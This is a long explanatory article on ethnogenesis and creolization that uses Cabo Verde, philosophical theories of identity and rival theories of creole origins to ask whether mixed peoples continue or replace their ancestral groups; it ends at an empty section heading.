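# New peoples formed from mixture: do they continue their ancestral groups or replace them?

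## Ethnogenesis, creolization and the question of continuity

Cabo Verde, a group of Atlantic islands about 600 kilometres west of Senegal, was uninhabited until the 1460s, when Portuguese settlers arrived and began bringing in enslaved people from the West African coast. About half a million people live there now. Nearly all of them speak Kriolu, a language that emerged after settlement and whose vocabulary comes mostly from Portuguese. Geneticists find both African and European ancestry in the population. The islanders call themselves Cabo Verdean. They do not count as Portuguese, Wolof or Mandinka, the last two being among the mainland peoples from whom the captives came.

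Other peoples began in a similar way. The Métis of Canada descend from European fur traders and Indigenous women, and the Garifuna of Central America descend from Africans and Caribbean islanders. Whether the older groups continue in these new peoples or have been replaced by them depends on how one defines a people and which part of its life one considers.

### The terms

Ethnogenesis is the formation of a new people with a name, a way of life and a sense of being distinct. The word comes from the Greek *ethnos* (a people or nation) and *genesis* (a coming into being). It dates from the mid-nineteenth century, and anthropologists took it up in the twentieth. Ethnogenesis covers more than the mixing of strangers. In *Approaches to the Archaeology of Ethnogenesis*, Hu (2013) gives the example of the Aluku, whose scattered communities of escaped slaves in South America united around the worship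 of a common set of oracles.

Creolization is the making of a new language or culture from several older ones in close and usually unequal contact. The word "creole" comes through French from the Portuguese *crioulo*, which goes back to *criar*, "to raise". It first meant a descendant of European colonists who was born in the colony, and it did not imply mixture. Its meaning still varies by place. In Suriname it means the descendants of enslaved Africans, while on Réunion it means anyone born on the island. Creole peoples do not always speak creole languages, and many Louisiana Creoles speak French, Spanish or English.

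Linguists define a creole more strictly, as a full native language that arose within a few generations among speakers of several languages. They have long disputed how creoles arise. A pidgin is a reduced contact language with few words, little grammar and no native speakers. A creole's lexifier is the language that gave it most of its words, and its substrate is the first languages of the people who adopted those words. Kriolu's lexifier is Portuguese, and its substrate is a group of West African languages. A mixed language, unlike a creole, is created by bilinguals who combine large, separable parts of their two languages. Michif, which some Métis speak, combines Cree verbs with French nouns.

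Admixture is the genetic result of interbreeding between previously separate populations. A parent group is one of the peoples from which a mixed people came.

Admixture alone does not make a people. Thousands of children may have a Portuguese father and a Wolof mother without forming a new people, because they grow up as members of the father's group or the mother's. For a new people to form, those of mixed descent must also marry largely among themselves, hand on a way of life, and come to be seen as a separate group, both by themselves and by their neighbours. Politics often plays a large part in this. Hanson and Kurtz (2007), in *Ethnogenesis, Imperial Acculturation on the Frontiers, and the Production of Ethnic Identity*, trace both the Métis and the Genízaro of New Mexico to the expansion of European empires into the North American frontier. Once a people exists, it can also take in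 members who have none of the founding ancestry.

### A people as a boundary

The most influential essay in this field, the Norwegian anthropologist Fredrik Barth's introduction to the case-study collection *Ethnic Groups and Boundaries* (1969), is about what makes a group distinct. Anthropologists of the time usually defined an ethnic group by four features: it reproduces itself biologically, its members share basic values, they communicate with one another, and they and others identify them as a distinct category. Most scholars considered shared culture the most important. Barth instead emphasized identification as a distinct category and treated common culture as largely a result of it. He wrote that scholars should study the boundary that defines the group, not "the cultural stuff that it encloses".

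He used "boundary" to mean a social arrangement, which may or may not match a territorial border. It includes criteria for membership, signs such as dress or speech that members use to identify themselves, and rules about which dealings with outsiders are proper. For instance, members may trade with anyone but marry and worship only within the group.

Barth had a logical reason for the change. If a people is defined only by its customs, then its own ancestors, whose customs were different, were not members, and nobody can say whose history the historian is telling. He also drew on his fieldwork, where Pathans (Pashtuns) from the southern mountains told him that the Pathans of Swat, farther north, lived so badly by Pathan standards that they were "no longer Pathan". The outward organization of the Swat people did look more like that of their Panjabi neighbours. But when Barth explained the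 conditions in Swat, the southerners grudgingly agreed that the people there were still Pathans, and that they themselves might act the same way in those conditions.

People also cross ethnic boundaries without weakening them. The Yao, a hill people on the southern edge of the Chinese area, took in outsiders at a rate of 10 per cent a generation, according to the fieldwork that Barth cites. Most were children whom a Yao householder bought, adopted and brought fully into the household's rituals, including the worship of its ancestors. If the rate holds steady, and the newcomers have no Yao forebears and marry and have children like everyone else, the share of ancestry from the starting population after *n* generations is 0.9 to the power *n*. This share falls to 48 per cent after seven generations and 12 per cent after twenty. On those assumptions, the Yao could replace most of their ancestry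 in two centuries while they and their neighbours still considered them the same people.

Eriksen and Jakoubek, in *Ethnic groups, boundaries and beyond*, say this flow of people led Barth to ask how boundaries last. They also complain that scholars cite his essay ritually but seldom engage with its content. As a result, scholars overlook that Barth did think culture was relevant. He held that ethnic groups persist as significant units only if they go with marked differences in behaviour, but he denied that those differences must stay the same.

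Barth's test is hard for peoples formed by mixture to pass. Ethnic boundaries now separate Cabo Verdeans from both the Portuguese and the Wolof, so by this test they continue neither group, however much they inherited from both. If two peoples merged so thoroughly that nobody could tell them apart, both would have ended, even if all their songs and recipes survived.

There is some reason to use the test cautiously here. Barth thought it misleading to model ethnic relations on peoples with separate histories who meet in a colonial setting, which is how most creole peoples began. In such settings, members also do not set the group's boundary alone. Hu separates three things that "ethnicity" tends to conflate: how insiders see membership, how outsiders treat them, and how institutions such as states and universities classify them. Barth allowed for outside pressure, and remarked that the majority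 who shut out Europe's outcast groups did most to keep up the boundary, but this pressure is much greater in a slave society.

### Trees and braided rivers

Barth also argued that an ethnic group can have a line of descent in the biologist's sense, because its boundary marks off a continuing unit, but that a culture cannot, because its elements come from everywhere and pass freely between groups. The American anthropologist John Moore attacked the idea of single lines of descent on different grounds. In *The Cheyenne Nation* (1988), he argued that the Cheyenne of the Great Plains "have cosmopolitan origins", like every nation in the world, and that scholars were wrong to picture tribal societies as static crystals.

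In 1994 Moore turned this into a general critique of cladistics, the method by which biologists arrange species on a tree whose branches split but never rejoin. According to Alexandra Robinson's abstract in Public Anthropology's *American Anthropologist 1994*, he objected that the method requires tracing every line back to a single ancestral species, which does not fit the recorded histories of peoples. He also warned against treating differences of quantity, such as how common a gene is, as differences of kind. An anthropologist who worked on the Human Genome Diversity Project, a plan to sample DNA from peoples around the world, made the same point about the Lakota in Cultural Survival's *Native Americans, Scientists, and the HGDP*. The Lakota had long married into other tribes, and any "Lakota gene" would also turn up among the Cheyenne, Crow or Assiniboine, in different proportions.

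The usual image for this view is a braided river, whose channels part, rejoin and part again. A people can descend from several earlier groups, and one group can contribute to several later peoples. In *Ethnogenesis, Regional Integration, and Ecology in Prehistoric Amazonia*, Hornborg (2005) applied similar thinking to the scattered language groups of the Amazon. He explained their distribution by exchange between regions rather than by the migration of whole "peoples", as older accounts had.

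Geneticists knew of this difficulty long before Moore wrote. *Genetic Trees, Admixture, and Mosaics* (Sommer 2024) quotes the statistician Felix Bernstein, who objected in 1931 that the human family tree does not look like a tree, because the stems have grown into one another from the roots up. Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza, the leading builder of genetic trees, granted in 1973 that a network might suit nearby populations better, but added that methods for estimating one did not yet exist. In 1994 he and two colleagues tested the effect of mixture by adding to their tree an invented population, 60 per cent English and 40 per cent Ainu (an indigenous people of northern Japan). One remedy they considered was to leave out populations they suspected of being mixed, but this would remove the very peoples at issue here.

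The river model can be overstated, however. Anthropologists have fitted trees to 21 sets of cultural traits, including basketry, house types and puberty rites, and to 21 sets of traits from animals and fossils. They scored each fit on a scale where 1 means that no trait had to arise separately on different branches. The biological sets averaged 0.61 and the cultural ones 0.59, a difference easily explained by chance. So a good deal of culture does seem to pass from parent to child communities, much as it would in a tree. But this result is about traits, and weaving patterns may pass down separate lines even while the weavers' families intermarry. It is also an average, and a tree is the wrong model for a people known to have two parent groups, because it must place that people on one branch.

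Barth and Moore disagree less than the images suggest. Barth describes the continuity of a group that already exists and takes people in, as the Yao did, while Moore's complaint is about where such groups come from. A people can form from several ancestral groups and still have one continuous boundary from its founding onwards.

### The respects in which a people continues

A people can descend from an earlier group without continuing it. A later group continues an earlier one if it carries that group on in some stated respect, and replaces it if it takes that group's place without carrying it on in that respect. A claim that one people continues or replaces another is therefore incomplete until it specifies the respect. Seven respects recur in arguments about such cases, and Cabo Verde shows that a people can continue an earlier group in some of them but not in others.

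| Respect | What continuation would mean | Cabo Verde |
|---|---|---|
| Descent | Members have ancestors in the earlier group | Yes, on both the Portuguese and the West African side |
| Language | They speak its language, or one that grew out of it | Mostly Portuguese words; no West African language came down whole |
| Institutions | Its churches, laws, offices or kin groups go on working | The Catholic Church and much Portuguese law; no mainland kingdom |
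| Territory | They live on its land | Neither; the islands were empty |
| Name | They bear its name | Neither |
| Self-understanding | They think of themselves as that people | Neither; they think of themselves as Cabo Verdean |
| Recognition by others | Outsiders treat them as that people | Neither; outsiders treat them as a nation of their own |

People who care most about descent will say that the islanders continue their African forebears, and those who go by name or self-understanding will disagree, though both have the facts right. A "no" in the table does not mean replacement, because a new people can form alongside its ancestral groups. The Wolof still live in Senegal, and nobody on the islands took their place.

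Some of these respects are easy to confuse. Max Weber, whose definition Hu adopts, held that ethnic identity rests on a *belief* in common ancestry. That belief is part of a group's self-understanding, and it may be false as a matter of descent. Recognition by others can also diverge from language and kinship. In Darfur, some Fur farmers took up the life of the Baggara, who are cattle-herding Arabs. Barth describes a camp of these Fur nomads who still spoke Fur and had relatives in the villages, but the villagers treated them much as they treated any Baggara.

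### What becomes of the parents

Whether a new people continues or replaces its ancestral groups also depends heavily on whether those groups still exist. In a merger with surviving parents, the parent groups go on existing alongside the new people, as in Cabo Verde. In a complete merger, at least two of the parent groups no longer exist apart from the new people. Something close to this happened in the American Southeast after Hernando de Soto's Spanish expedition of 1539 to 1543. War and new diseases broke up the region's chiefdoms, survivors of many groups banded together, and by 1700 most of the "tribes" Europeans met there were fairly recent composites. Many cases fall between these two types, with one parent group gone and another flourishing.

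Whether the parent groups survive affects what evidence is available. A linguist can compare Kriolu with Portuguese and Wolof to see what came from each, though the parent languages have also changed since the 1460s. After a complete merger, often the only evidence of the parent groups is what the new people kept and what outsiders happened to write down. Sommer notes that geneticists face the same problem when they want to measure the shares of parent populations that no longer exist unmixed.

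Whether an ancestral group survives elsewhere also matters for judging what was lost. The evidence can show, respect by respect, what was carried on, but whether anything that mattered was lost is a question of value. Two people may agree on every line of the table above and still disagree on that question. One regards the end of Wolof speech on the islands as a minor change, because millions of people speak Wolof on the mainland. The other answers that this was no comfort to the captives, who lost the language by force and could not pass it on to their grandchildren. The first argument does not apply to a complete merger, since a language that dies out there has no speakers anywhere else. Even then, the loss may be judged differently if the speakers freely gave up the language for one they liked better.

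## Philosophical arguments: can two peoples survive as one?

People often want to say that two parent groups, A and B, both live on in C, the people formed by their complete merger, but this is contradictory if taken literally. The contradiction follows if we assume that a people survives only if some later people is the same people as it.

1. A survives the merger, so A is the same people as C.
2. B survives the merger, so B is the same people as C.
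3. Two things that are the same as a third are the same as each other, so A is the same people as B.
4. But A and B were different peoples, with different members and languages.

The third step is a matter of logic, and the fourth is a matter of history. That leaves four possible responses. C may be neither A nor B, so that both ended. C may be only one of them. A and B may be long histories that share their later part. Or the opening assumption that survival requires identity may be wrong, and A and B may each continue in C to some degree.

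A merger is even harder to analyze when the parent groups survive, because those groups have also split. Some Wolof stayed on the mainland while slavers took others to Cabo Verde, where their descendants merged with those of other peoples. Philosophers call the splitting fission and the merging fusion, and they have mostly studied both through science-fiction stories about persons. Social groups actually undergo both, so Faller (2019) argues in *How groups persist* that a theory of groups cannot dismiss them as freak cases.

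### Neither people, or only one

"Neither" is easier to accept as a verdict on Cabo Verde, where the parent groups still exist elsewhere, than on a complete merger. Nearly everyone would agree that a people who take in one foreign household a year, a slower rate than the Yao's, remain the same people. If they take in two a year, or ten, or fifty, at some point the newcomers outnumber them and "neither" starts to seem right. Yet it is hard to believe that one more household could end a people. If the line is vague, like the line between bald and not bald, then the right verdict on many mergers is "unsettled", and "neither" fits only the most even ones.

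The answer "only one" fits lopsided mergers, such as a large people absorbing a small one. In an even merger, neither parent people has a better claim to be the survivor. The British philosopher Derek Parfit (1971), in *Personal Identity*, raised the same objection using an imaginary case in which surgeons divide a man's brain and put each half into a new body. Both resulting people have his character and seem to remember his life. Because they are exactly alike, he cannot be one of them rather than the other.

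Both exits need a rule for telling which mergers end a people. Aristotle looked for a similar rule in *Politics*, in the fourth century BC. When a democracy replaced a tyranny, some people refused to honour the old contracts, saying that the tyrant had made them and not the state. This led Aristotle to ask what makes a state the same state over time. He thought it superficial to look only at the place and the inhabitants. He argued that a city is a partnership of citizens in a constitution, by which he meant the arrangement of its offices, especially the highest. A city therefore becomes a different city when its constitution changes form, even if every citizen stays, just as the same singers can make up a tragic chorus and then a comic one. It remains the same city as long as the constitution does, even if the inhabitants are entirely different.

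By this rule, a merged people that keeps A's offices and laws is A with additional citizens, and one that sets up a new form of government is neither A nor B. But Aristotle's comparisons are all about kinds of arrangement, and two neighbouring democracies are not one city just because they are the same kind. The rule must also require that a single partnership has carried on. Even then, it is a rule about states rather than peoples. The French have had many constitutions since 1789, and few would say that each produced a new people, while some peoples have never had common offices at all. Aristotle's test therefore works best for the continuation of institutions. He added that whether a state should honour its engagements after a change of government is "quite another question". The same is true of a merged people's treaties and debts, since its members may have good reason to keep A's promises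 even if A has ended.

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in *Elements of Philosophy* (1655), asked whether a city is the same city in different ages, and criticized three theories of sameness. If sameness lay in matter, a court would punish a different man from the one who committed the crime, because a man's body is always changing. If it lay in the sum of a thing's properties, a man would become someone else by standing up. Hobbes tested the third theory, that sameness lies in form, with the ship of Theseus, whose planks the Athenians replaced one by one. If someone had kept the old planks and reassembled them in the same order, two ships would both be the original, which is absurd. This is the merger paradox in reverse, because two later things would each be the same as one earlier thing.

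Hobbes answered that one must first ask "by what name anything is called" before judging whether it is still the same. Socrates in old age is the same man as the infant Socrates but not the same body. A river is the same as long as it flows from the same source, even as its water changes, and a city is the same as long as its acts "proceed continually from the same institution", even as its people change. But he took "ship" to name matter in a certain shape, so a ship with some new planks is "partly the same, and partly not the same".

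If shipwrights broke up two ships and built a new one from half the planks of each, the new ship would, in Hobbes's terms, be partly the same as both. This is not a contradiction, because being partly the same as something is not being identical to it. C can likewise be partly A and partly B if "people" means a body of kin. If it means a political body, C is whichever parent's institutions still govern, or neither. Much of the paradox comes from not saying which meaning is intended. Hobbes's method does not help when two sides understand each other's meaning but disagree about which meaning matters.

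### Rival heirs

The American philosopher Robert Nozick (1981), in *Personal Identity through Time*, a section of his book *Philosophical Explanations*, proposed that a later thing is the same as an earlier thing only if it is the earlier thing's closest continuer. A continuer must have grown out of the earlier thing causally, so resemblance alone is not enough. It must also be closer than every rival, so if two candidates tie for closest, neither is the original. Finally, it must be close enough, because the best of several poor candidates may not be the original.

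One of Nozick's examples is about the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers whom the Nazis drove out of Austria and Germany. He imagines that the Circle had twenty members and that three of them kept meeting in Istanbul. In 1943 the three hear that all the others are dead, and they announce that they are now the Vienna Circle. In 1945 they learn that nine members reached the United States and kept meeting there. They concede that the American group is the Vienna Circle and that their own is an offshoot.

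This rule alone does not prevent the merger paradox. After a complete merger, C is the only successor, so it is the closest continuer of both A and B. Nozick's second condition prevents the paradox by requiring that the earlier thing also be the later thing's closest predecessor. C has two predecessors, and at most one can be the closest. So C is the same people as the parent it continues more closely, provided it continues that parent closely enough. If it continues both equally, it is the same people as neither.

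The rule gives stranger results when parent groups survive. Suppose an island community drew most of its way of life from the Wolof. While the mainland Wolof keep more of the old way of life, the islanders are an offshoot. If a disaster then destroyed the mainland Wolof, the islanders could become the Wolof people, although nothing had changed on the island. The British philosopher Harold Noonan rejects such results in *Personal Identity* (a book with the same title as Parfit's paper). In his view, whether one thing is the same as another can depend only on facts about those two things. On his simpler account of the Istanbul case, the members there claimed a title in 1943 and turned out to be wrong, and no group came into being or ceased to exist because of what happened in America.

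Noonan's account seems better for peoples too. "The Wolof" can work like a title that several communities have some claim to. Nozick's rule suits cases where only the community with the best claim can take a seat or inherit a treaty. But the result of that competition shows little about how much of Wolof life continues on the island. Nozick did not think that everything important depends on winning. According to Noonan, he said that a person about to split into two equal continuers should not pay a lot of money to have one of them eliminated, even though this would break the tie and so ensure the person's own survival. Similarly, nobody should think that destroying the mainland Wolof would help the Wolof people survive.

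Nozick's rule also has trouble when the original lingers. He imagined surgeons moving half of a dying man's brain to a new body while the old body remains alive for a time. He thought the man might survive in the new body if the old one lasted another minute, but not if it lasted three years. He never found a principled place to draw the line, and believed that any notion of identity over time would run into such puzzles. Parent groups usually linger, because a few unmixed villages may remain for generations after most of the people have merged, yet few would say that C became A's heir only on the day the last of these villagers died.

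### Two histories with a shared later part

The third way to avoid the contradiction comes from the American philosopher David Lewis, who was writing about a person who divides. He thought of a person as a series of stages, where a stage is the person during a brief time. As Parfit summarized the view in a 1976 reply, there are two persons from the start, who share their stages before the division and have separate ones afterwards. A merger reverses the order. A consists of the early A-stages plus all the stages since the merger, and B consists of the early B-stages plus the same later ones. C is the stretch of history they share. Both survive as two peoples, so the contradiction disappears.

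Wilhelm (2020), in *The Stage Theory of Groups*, proposes that a group is a whole made up of group-stages, each of which is some individuals at a particular time.

An obvious objection is that a census would count one people where, according to the theory, there are two. Lewis answered the same objection about persons by arguing that we often count two things as one where they overlap. For example, we would say that someone who crosses the stretch where two roads run together has crossed one road.

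It is also unclear who is speaking when a merged people says "we". Suppose C's elders declare, "We lived in this valley before the others came." This is true of A and false of B, yet A and B now have all the same members, so whatever one says, the other says too. Noonan similarly points out that when two persons share a present stage, neither can have a thought that the other lacks. Parfit objected that Lewis had to misdescribe the ordinary wish to survive to make his view agree with common sense. Lewis (1983) replied in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, under the heading "Two minds with but a single thought". This problem looks less serious for peoples, because "we" is already plural and the elders can say that some of their forebears lived in the valley first.

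The most serious difficulty arises when the parent groups survive, because their histories then divide as well as join. The Wolof of 1400 would have been at least two peoples living in the same villages, one that would stay in Senegal and one that would end up in Cabo Verde. Nobody alive in 1400 could have told them apart, and their number would have depended on where ships sailed a century later. Faller finds it implausible that groups coincide like this before they split, which leads him to a different stage theory. On such theories, "the Wolof" refers to a present stage, and "C was once A" is true if the right relation links C's present stage to an earlier stage of A. C can bear that relation to both A and B even if A and B are different peoples.

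This theory solves the logical problem and fits how people talk, since the relation that counts as "the right one" can change with the context. But people who argue about whether the Wolof continue in Cabo Verde disagree about which relation counts, and the theory doesn't settle that.

### Continuation by degrees

Parfit took the fourth option, and he considered fusion directly. Two people's bodies grow into one while they are unconscious, and one person wakes up who seems to remember both lives. Parfit called these apparent memories "q-memories". They depend on a real past experience in the way that ordinary memories do, but the experience may have been someone else's. Compatible traits can all survive. If one person loves Palladio and plans to visit Venice, and the other loves Giotto and plans to visit Padua, the new person will have both tastes and both plans. Incompatible traits of equal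 strength cancel out, so a lifelong Labour voter who fuses with a lifelong Conservative becomes a floating voter.

Parfit thought it less absurd to regard fusion as death than to regard division as death, because the person who results from fusion is not wholly like either of the original two. But he gave two reasons against calling it death. People often welcome treatments that change some of their traits and desires, and only the very self-satisfied would call this dying. And someone about to fuse could choose a partner as carefully as someone about to marry. He concluded that fusion is neither clearly survival nor clearly a failure to survive. What matters in survival can therefore come in degrees, whereas identity is all or nothing.

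He then distinguished two relations that talk of "survival" tends to conflate. Connectedness consists of direct links, as when a person remembers an experience or carries out an earlier plan. It comes in degrees and usually fades. Continuity needs only an overlapping chain of such links, so it can reach back to a time that nobody remembers. Parfit imagined beings who are like humans but reproduce by dividing. A chain of links joins each one to its remotest descendants, though they may remember nothing of its life. Parfit called any earlier individual in such a chain an "ancestral self" of the later ones. He then imagined other beings, who fuse every autumn and divide every spring. After enough years, everyone who lived before a certain date might be an ancestral self of everyone alive after some later date, and the phrase would apply too widely to be of much use. Descent among peoples has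 the same weakness. If peoples have repeatedly mixed and split, nearly every people in a region descends from nearly every earlier one. Saying that C descends from A then conveys little unless one adds how much of A's language or customs C inherited.

Parfit's view applies directly to peoples, because he used nations as his example of things whose identity puzzles nobody. He took it for granted that "Was England the same nation after 1066?" need not have an answer, and he wanted his readers to think of themselves in the same way. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he added the case of a club that stops meeting, until years later some of its members start a club with the same name and rules. If the old rules do not say how the club can be revived, there may be no answer to whether it is the same club. Parfit called such questions empty, because someone who knows what all the members did is not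 missing any fact.

His further claim, that identity is not what matters, applies less neatly to peoples. What matters for a person is largely memory, intention and character, and each has a rough counterpart in a people. Stories and records serve partly as memory, treaties and vows serve partly as intention, and language and custom are something like character. But a people has no experiences of its own to look forward to. Suppose A merges with B and nobody dies, so that every member of A survives as a person, and compare this with a case where an enemy kills them all. The people that remains could inherit just as much from A in both cases, if A's books and songs had already spread to B. Anyone who cared only about how much of A's culture continues would have to rank the two outcomes equally, which is plainly wrong. So what matters about a people includes what happens to its individual members,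 which a score for cultural continuation does not measure.

More can survive when two peoples fuse than when two persons do, at least while different members carry different traits. A person cannot vote both Labour and Conservative, but a people can have voters for both parties, temples of two religions and speakers of two languages. Parfit's comparison of fusion with marriage, however, fits only if both partners choose, and captives on a slave ship had no say in the merger that followed. His degrees of survival can measure how much came down from each parent group, but not whether those who lost the rest had any choice.

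### Whether peoples are things at all

All four exits assume that A, B and C are things that can be the same or different. In *Ethnicity without groups* (2003), the American sociologist Rogers Brubaker attacks this assumption, which he calls groupism: the habit of treating ethnic groups, nations and races as uniform, sharply bounded units that have interests and act on them, as when a journalist writes that "the Serbs" want something. He does not deny that ethnicity is real and powerful. He locates the reality of race in ways of classifying people and in the organizations that use them, so race can be real even if races do not exist, and he thinks the same of ethnicity.

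Brubaker distinguishes categories, which are labels that sort people, from groups. In his strict sense, a group is a bounded set of people who interact, recognize one another, feel solidarity and can act together. A category is at most a possible basis for a group. Brubaker uses "groupness" to mean the degree to which the people under a label form a group, which varies with time and place. Groupness can surge in a crisis and then fade, and it may never develop, even when leaders talk about a group in order to create it. Brubaker complains that Barth did not consistently distinguish categories from groups, and that the word "boundary" suggests a solid, enclosed thing.

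On this view, the question of whether A survived the merger splits into smaller ones. Did anyone go on using the label "A"? Did those who used it act together, and did officials treat it as a separate category? A historian can answer all of these without deciding whether C is A, so no paradox arises. Among the newer defenders of the sceptical view, Spiegel (2026) argues in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* that group behaviour is the synchronized behaviour of individuals who depend on one another. Spiegel also argues that the best-known arguments for treating groups as agents in their own right show only that doing so is convenient or habitual.

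Philosophers who believe in groups can accept much of this. Brubaker objects to treating groups as uniform and sealed off, and theories of group persistence do not need groups to be either. Wilhelm's group-stages are just some individuals at a time, who need not feel any solidarity. Lasagni (2022), in *Social Groups and the Problem of Persistence through Change*, starts from the idea that an organized group is a structure of positions that people fill. If someone replaces a retiring member of a journal's editorial board, nearly everyone would say that it is still the same board. A theory based on structure implies this, whereas a theory that equates the board with its members implies that it is a new board.

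A group's structure can also change, and Lasagni argues that the group survives changes within its "flexibility margins". She suggests finding these margins by looking at the social facts that gave the group its structure. Those facts can also make particular members essential. For example, a 2020 referendum cut the Italian parliament from 945 members to 600. If the constitution that set up the parliament also provides for such a change, the natural conclusion is that the same parliament continued with fewer seats.

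The idea of flexibility margins helps with some merged peoples. If A's law provides for adopting outsiders, taking in B may fall within A's margins, in which case the result is still A. But B may have a law of adoption too. Each people could then be right, by its own rules, that it had adopted the other, and the merged people, C, would be both A and B, which is the original contradiction. The idea of flexibility margins doesn't rule this out. Lasagni also limits her account to organized groups, such as committees, bands and teams. A people may contain many organized groups, including councils, churches and clans, but people can share an ethnicity without holding positions in any common structure.

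So the reply to Brubaker succeeds for a people's institutions but is weaker for the people as a whole. His alternative also has a gap. Even if there are no solid groups, some people alive today inherit A's land claims and sing A's songs, and they still need to know how far they are A's successors. *An Approach to the Existence and Persistence of Social Kinds* follows Parfit in asking under what conditions a social group survives, leaving aside whether it is identical with an earlier one. Someone who doubts that peoples are things can still ask a version of this question, about what was passed down and from whom.

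### A merged people, scored

In an invented case, an upland people and a coastal people merged completely three hundred years ago, and their descendants live mostly in the uplands. Scholars in this case have scored how much of each parent group the descendants carry on in five respects, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The two scores in a row need not add up to 1, since a merged people could keep both languages or both homelands.

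| Respect | From the uplanders | From the coastal people |
|---|---|---|
| Descent | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Language | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Institutions | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Territory | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Self-understanding | 0.4 | 0.6 |

An overall verdict depends on how much each respect counts. The overall score is the sum of the five scores, each multiplied by a weight, with the weights adding up to 1.

| Weights | Uplanders | Coastal people |
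|---|---|---|
| All five equal (0.2 each) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Descent 0.4, territory 0.3, the others 0.1 each | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Language 0.4, institutions 0.3, the others 0.1 each | 0.37 | 0.61 |

If the criteria are weighted equally, the parent peoples tie, and by Nozick's rule the merged people is neither of them. The uplanders are well ahead if descent and territory count most, and the coastal people are ahead if language and institutions do. The uplanders are ahead whenever 0.4 × descent + 0.7 × territory is more than 0.6 × language + 0.3 × institutions + 0.2 × self-understanding, where each term stands for the weight given to that criterion.

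We must also decide what total a parent group needs to continue. If it needs at least 0.6, the three sets of weights give "neither", "only the uplanders" and "only the coastal people". If 0.35 is enough, both parent groups continue under all three sets. So the same ten scores can yield every verdict, depending on the weights and the threshold.

The facts do limit the verdicts in some cases. If the uplanders had scored higher in all five respects, they would have come out ahead under any weights, and nobody could reasonably have named the coastal people as the main parent. Lopsided mergers are often like this, which may be why they seem easy to judge. Adding up scores also relies on the unstated assumption that a strong claim to territory can make up for a lost language. Some people would reject this, and a poet might answer that nothing can make up for such a loss.

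More research would not settle the even case. Better genealogies might change the 0.7 to 0.65, but they cannot show how much descent should count. Knowing why the question is being asked can help. A court deciding who inherits the uplanders' grazing rights has reason to give most weight to descent and territory, while a school deciding whose poetry to teach has reason to care more about language. Neither is mistaken, even though they reach opposite verdicts.

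Barrette (2008) explains in *The Rationality of Self-Revolutions* that Nozick thought people assign weights to their reasons rather than discover them, and that this also shapes what counts as being the same person later. Using a people's own values to set the weights in a similar way is harder, because its members may assign different weights and may change their minds over time. The uplanders before the merger may have cared most about their land, while their descendants care most about the language that came from the coast. A survey could establish what each generation valued, but not whose values should decide.

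## Comparative linguistics: what creole languages keep from their parents

The invented uplanders and coastal people each had a single score for language. Real languages are harder to score because their words, sounds and grammar can come from different places. In Haitian Creole, *en, de, twa, kat* ("one, two, three, four") clearly come from the French *un, deux, trois, quatre*. But "the book" is *liv la*, with the article after the noun, where French has *le livre*. Fongbe, a West African language that many captives in Haiti had spoken, also puts its article after the noun. The word *la* looks French, but its position could come from either Fongbe or French, since French speakers can also put *là* after a noun, as in *ce livre-là* ("that book there").

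Linguists usually argue over such details to defend an account of how creoles began. Each account implies a different answer to whether a creole continues its parent languages.

### Five accounts of how creoles began

Derek Bickerton argued in 1981 that the first children on a plantation heard mostly a pidgin too meagre to serve as a native language, and that they filled the gaps from an innate default grammar, the "bioprogram". This would explain why creoles on opposite sides of the world resemble one another. If Bickerton was right, a creole's words continue the lexifier, but much of its grammar continues no earlier language. Part of his evidence was that creoles put their markers of tense, mood and aspect (whether an action is finished or under way) in a fixed order. But *Recombination Feature Pool and Population Structure* attributes a rigid order of these markers to all natural languages.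 If so, the order is not evidence that creoles began in a special way.

The American linguist John McWhorter also believes there was a break, but he explains it without a bioprogram. In his view, enslaved adults learned a European language incompletely, and they and their descendants built what they had learned into a full language. He argued in *The world's simplest grammars are creole grammars* (2001) that older languages have had thousands of years to become complicated and creoles have not. He also proposed that a typical young creole lacks three things: inflectional endings, tones that distinguish one-syllable words or mark grammar, and word-building affixes with unpredictable meanings.

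Some creoles have a documented pidgin stage. Tok Pisin, a national language of Papua New Guinea, grew out of a pidgin, and so did a creole form of Chinook Jargon, a trade language of the Pacific Northwest. The dispute is mainly about plantation creoles, whose early stages left few documents. In the 2017 discussion under *No creoles?*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, McWhorter argued that Haitian differs from its source languages in the same way as Tok Pisin does, so there is no reason to suppose it had a different origin. Another contributor pointed out that Haitian verbs generally come from French infinitives, which speakers of pidgin French use for every tense and person. But the infinitive of most French verbs sounds just like the past participle (*manger*, *mangé*), which weakens this evidence.

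The Canadian linguist Claire Lefebvre found much more continuity with Africa. According to her relexification hypothesis, speakers of Fongbe and related languages kept their own grammar and replaced the sound of each word with a French one. Haitian Creole would then continue Fongbe in its grammar and French in the sounds of its words. But captives in most colonies spoke many languages, and a linguist who may choose among all of them can find an African source for almost any feature. Linguists call this problem the cafeteria principle, and it applies equally to those who search the many regional dialects of French or English.

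Robert Chaudenson and Salikoko Mufwene regard creoles as descendants of their lexifiers, much as French and Spanish are descendants of Latin. Mufwene's founder principle, named after a similar effect in genetics, explains how this could happen even where Europeans were a small minority. The first captives in a colony learned the settlers' everyday dialects. As the plantations grew, newcomers soon outnumbered both groups and had little contact with Europeans, so they learned from the captives already there. Each wave added some African features, but the founders had already shaped most of the language. Like the outsiders whom the Yao adopted, newcomers could replace most of a community's ancestry without replacing its language.

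Sarah Thomason and Terrence Kaufman (1988) concluded instead that creoles have no single parent. Children usually learn words and grammar together from the previous generation, and both change gradually. In the Language Log discussion, Thomason argued that Haitian's words and grammar were not passed on together. Its vocabulary is overwhelmingly French, but few of its grammatical features are clearly French, and ordinary change would have taken a very long time to remove so much French grammar. She treats the creole of Réunion, which kept much more French grammar, as a "semi-creole".

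| Account | Main source of the grammar | What the creole continues |
|---|---|---|
| Bickerton | An innate default | The lexifier's words |
| McWhorter | What survived a break, rebuilt by speakers | The lexifier's words and some grammar from either side |
| Lefebvre | The substrate | The lexifier's words and the substrate's grammar |
| Chaudenson and Mufwene | Colonial dialects of the lexifier | Chiefly the lexifier |
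| Thomason and Kaufman | Several sources | No single parent as a whole |

Different creoles may need different explanations. Perez (2023) concludes in *Contact languages* that only a combination of approaches may explain all the individual cases, and the difference between Haiti and Réunion supports this.

### The evidence for a creole type

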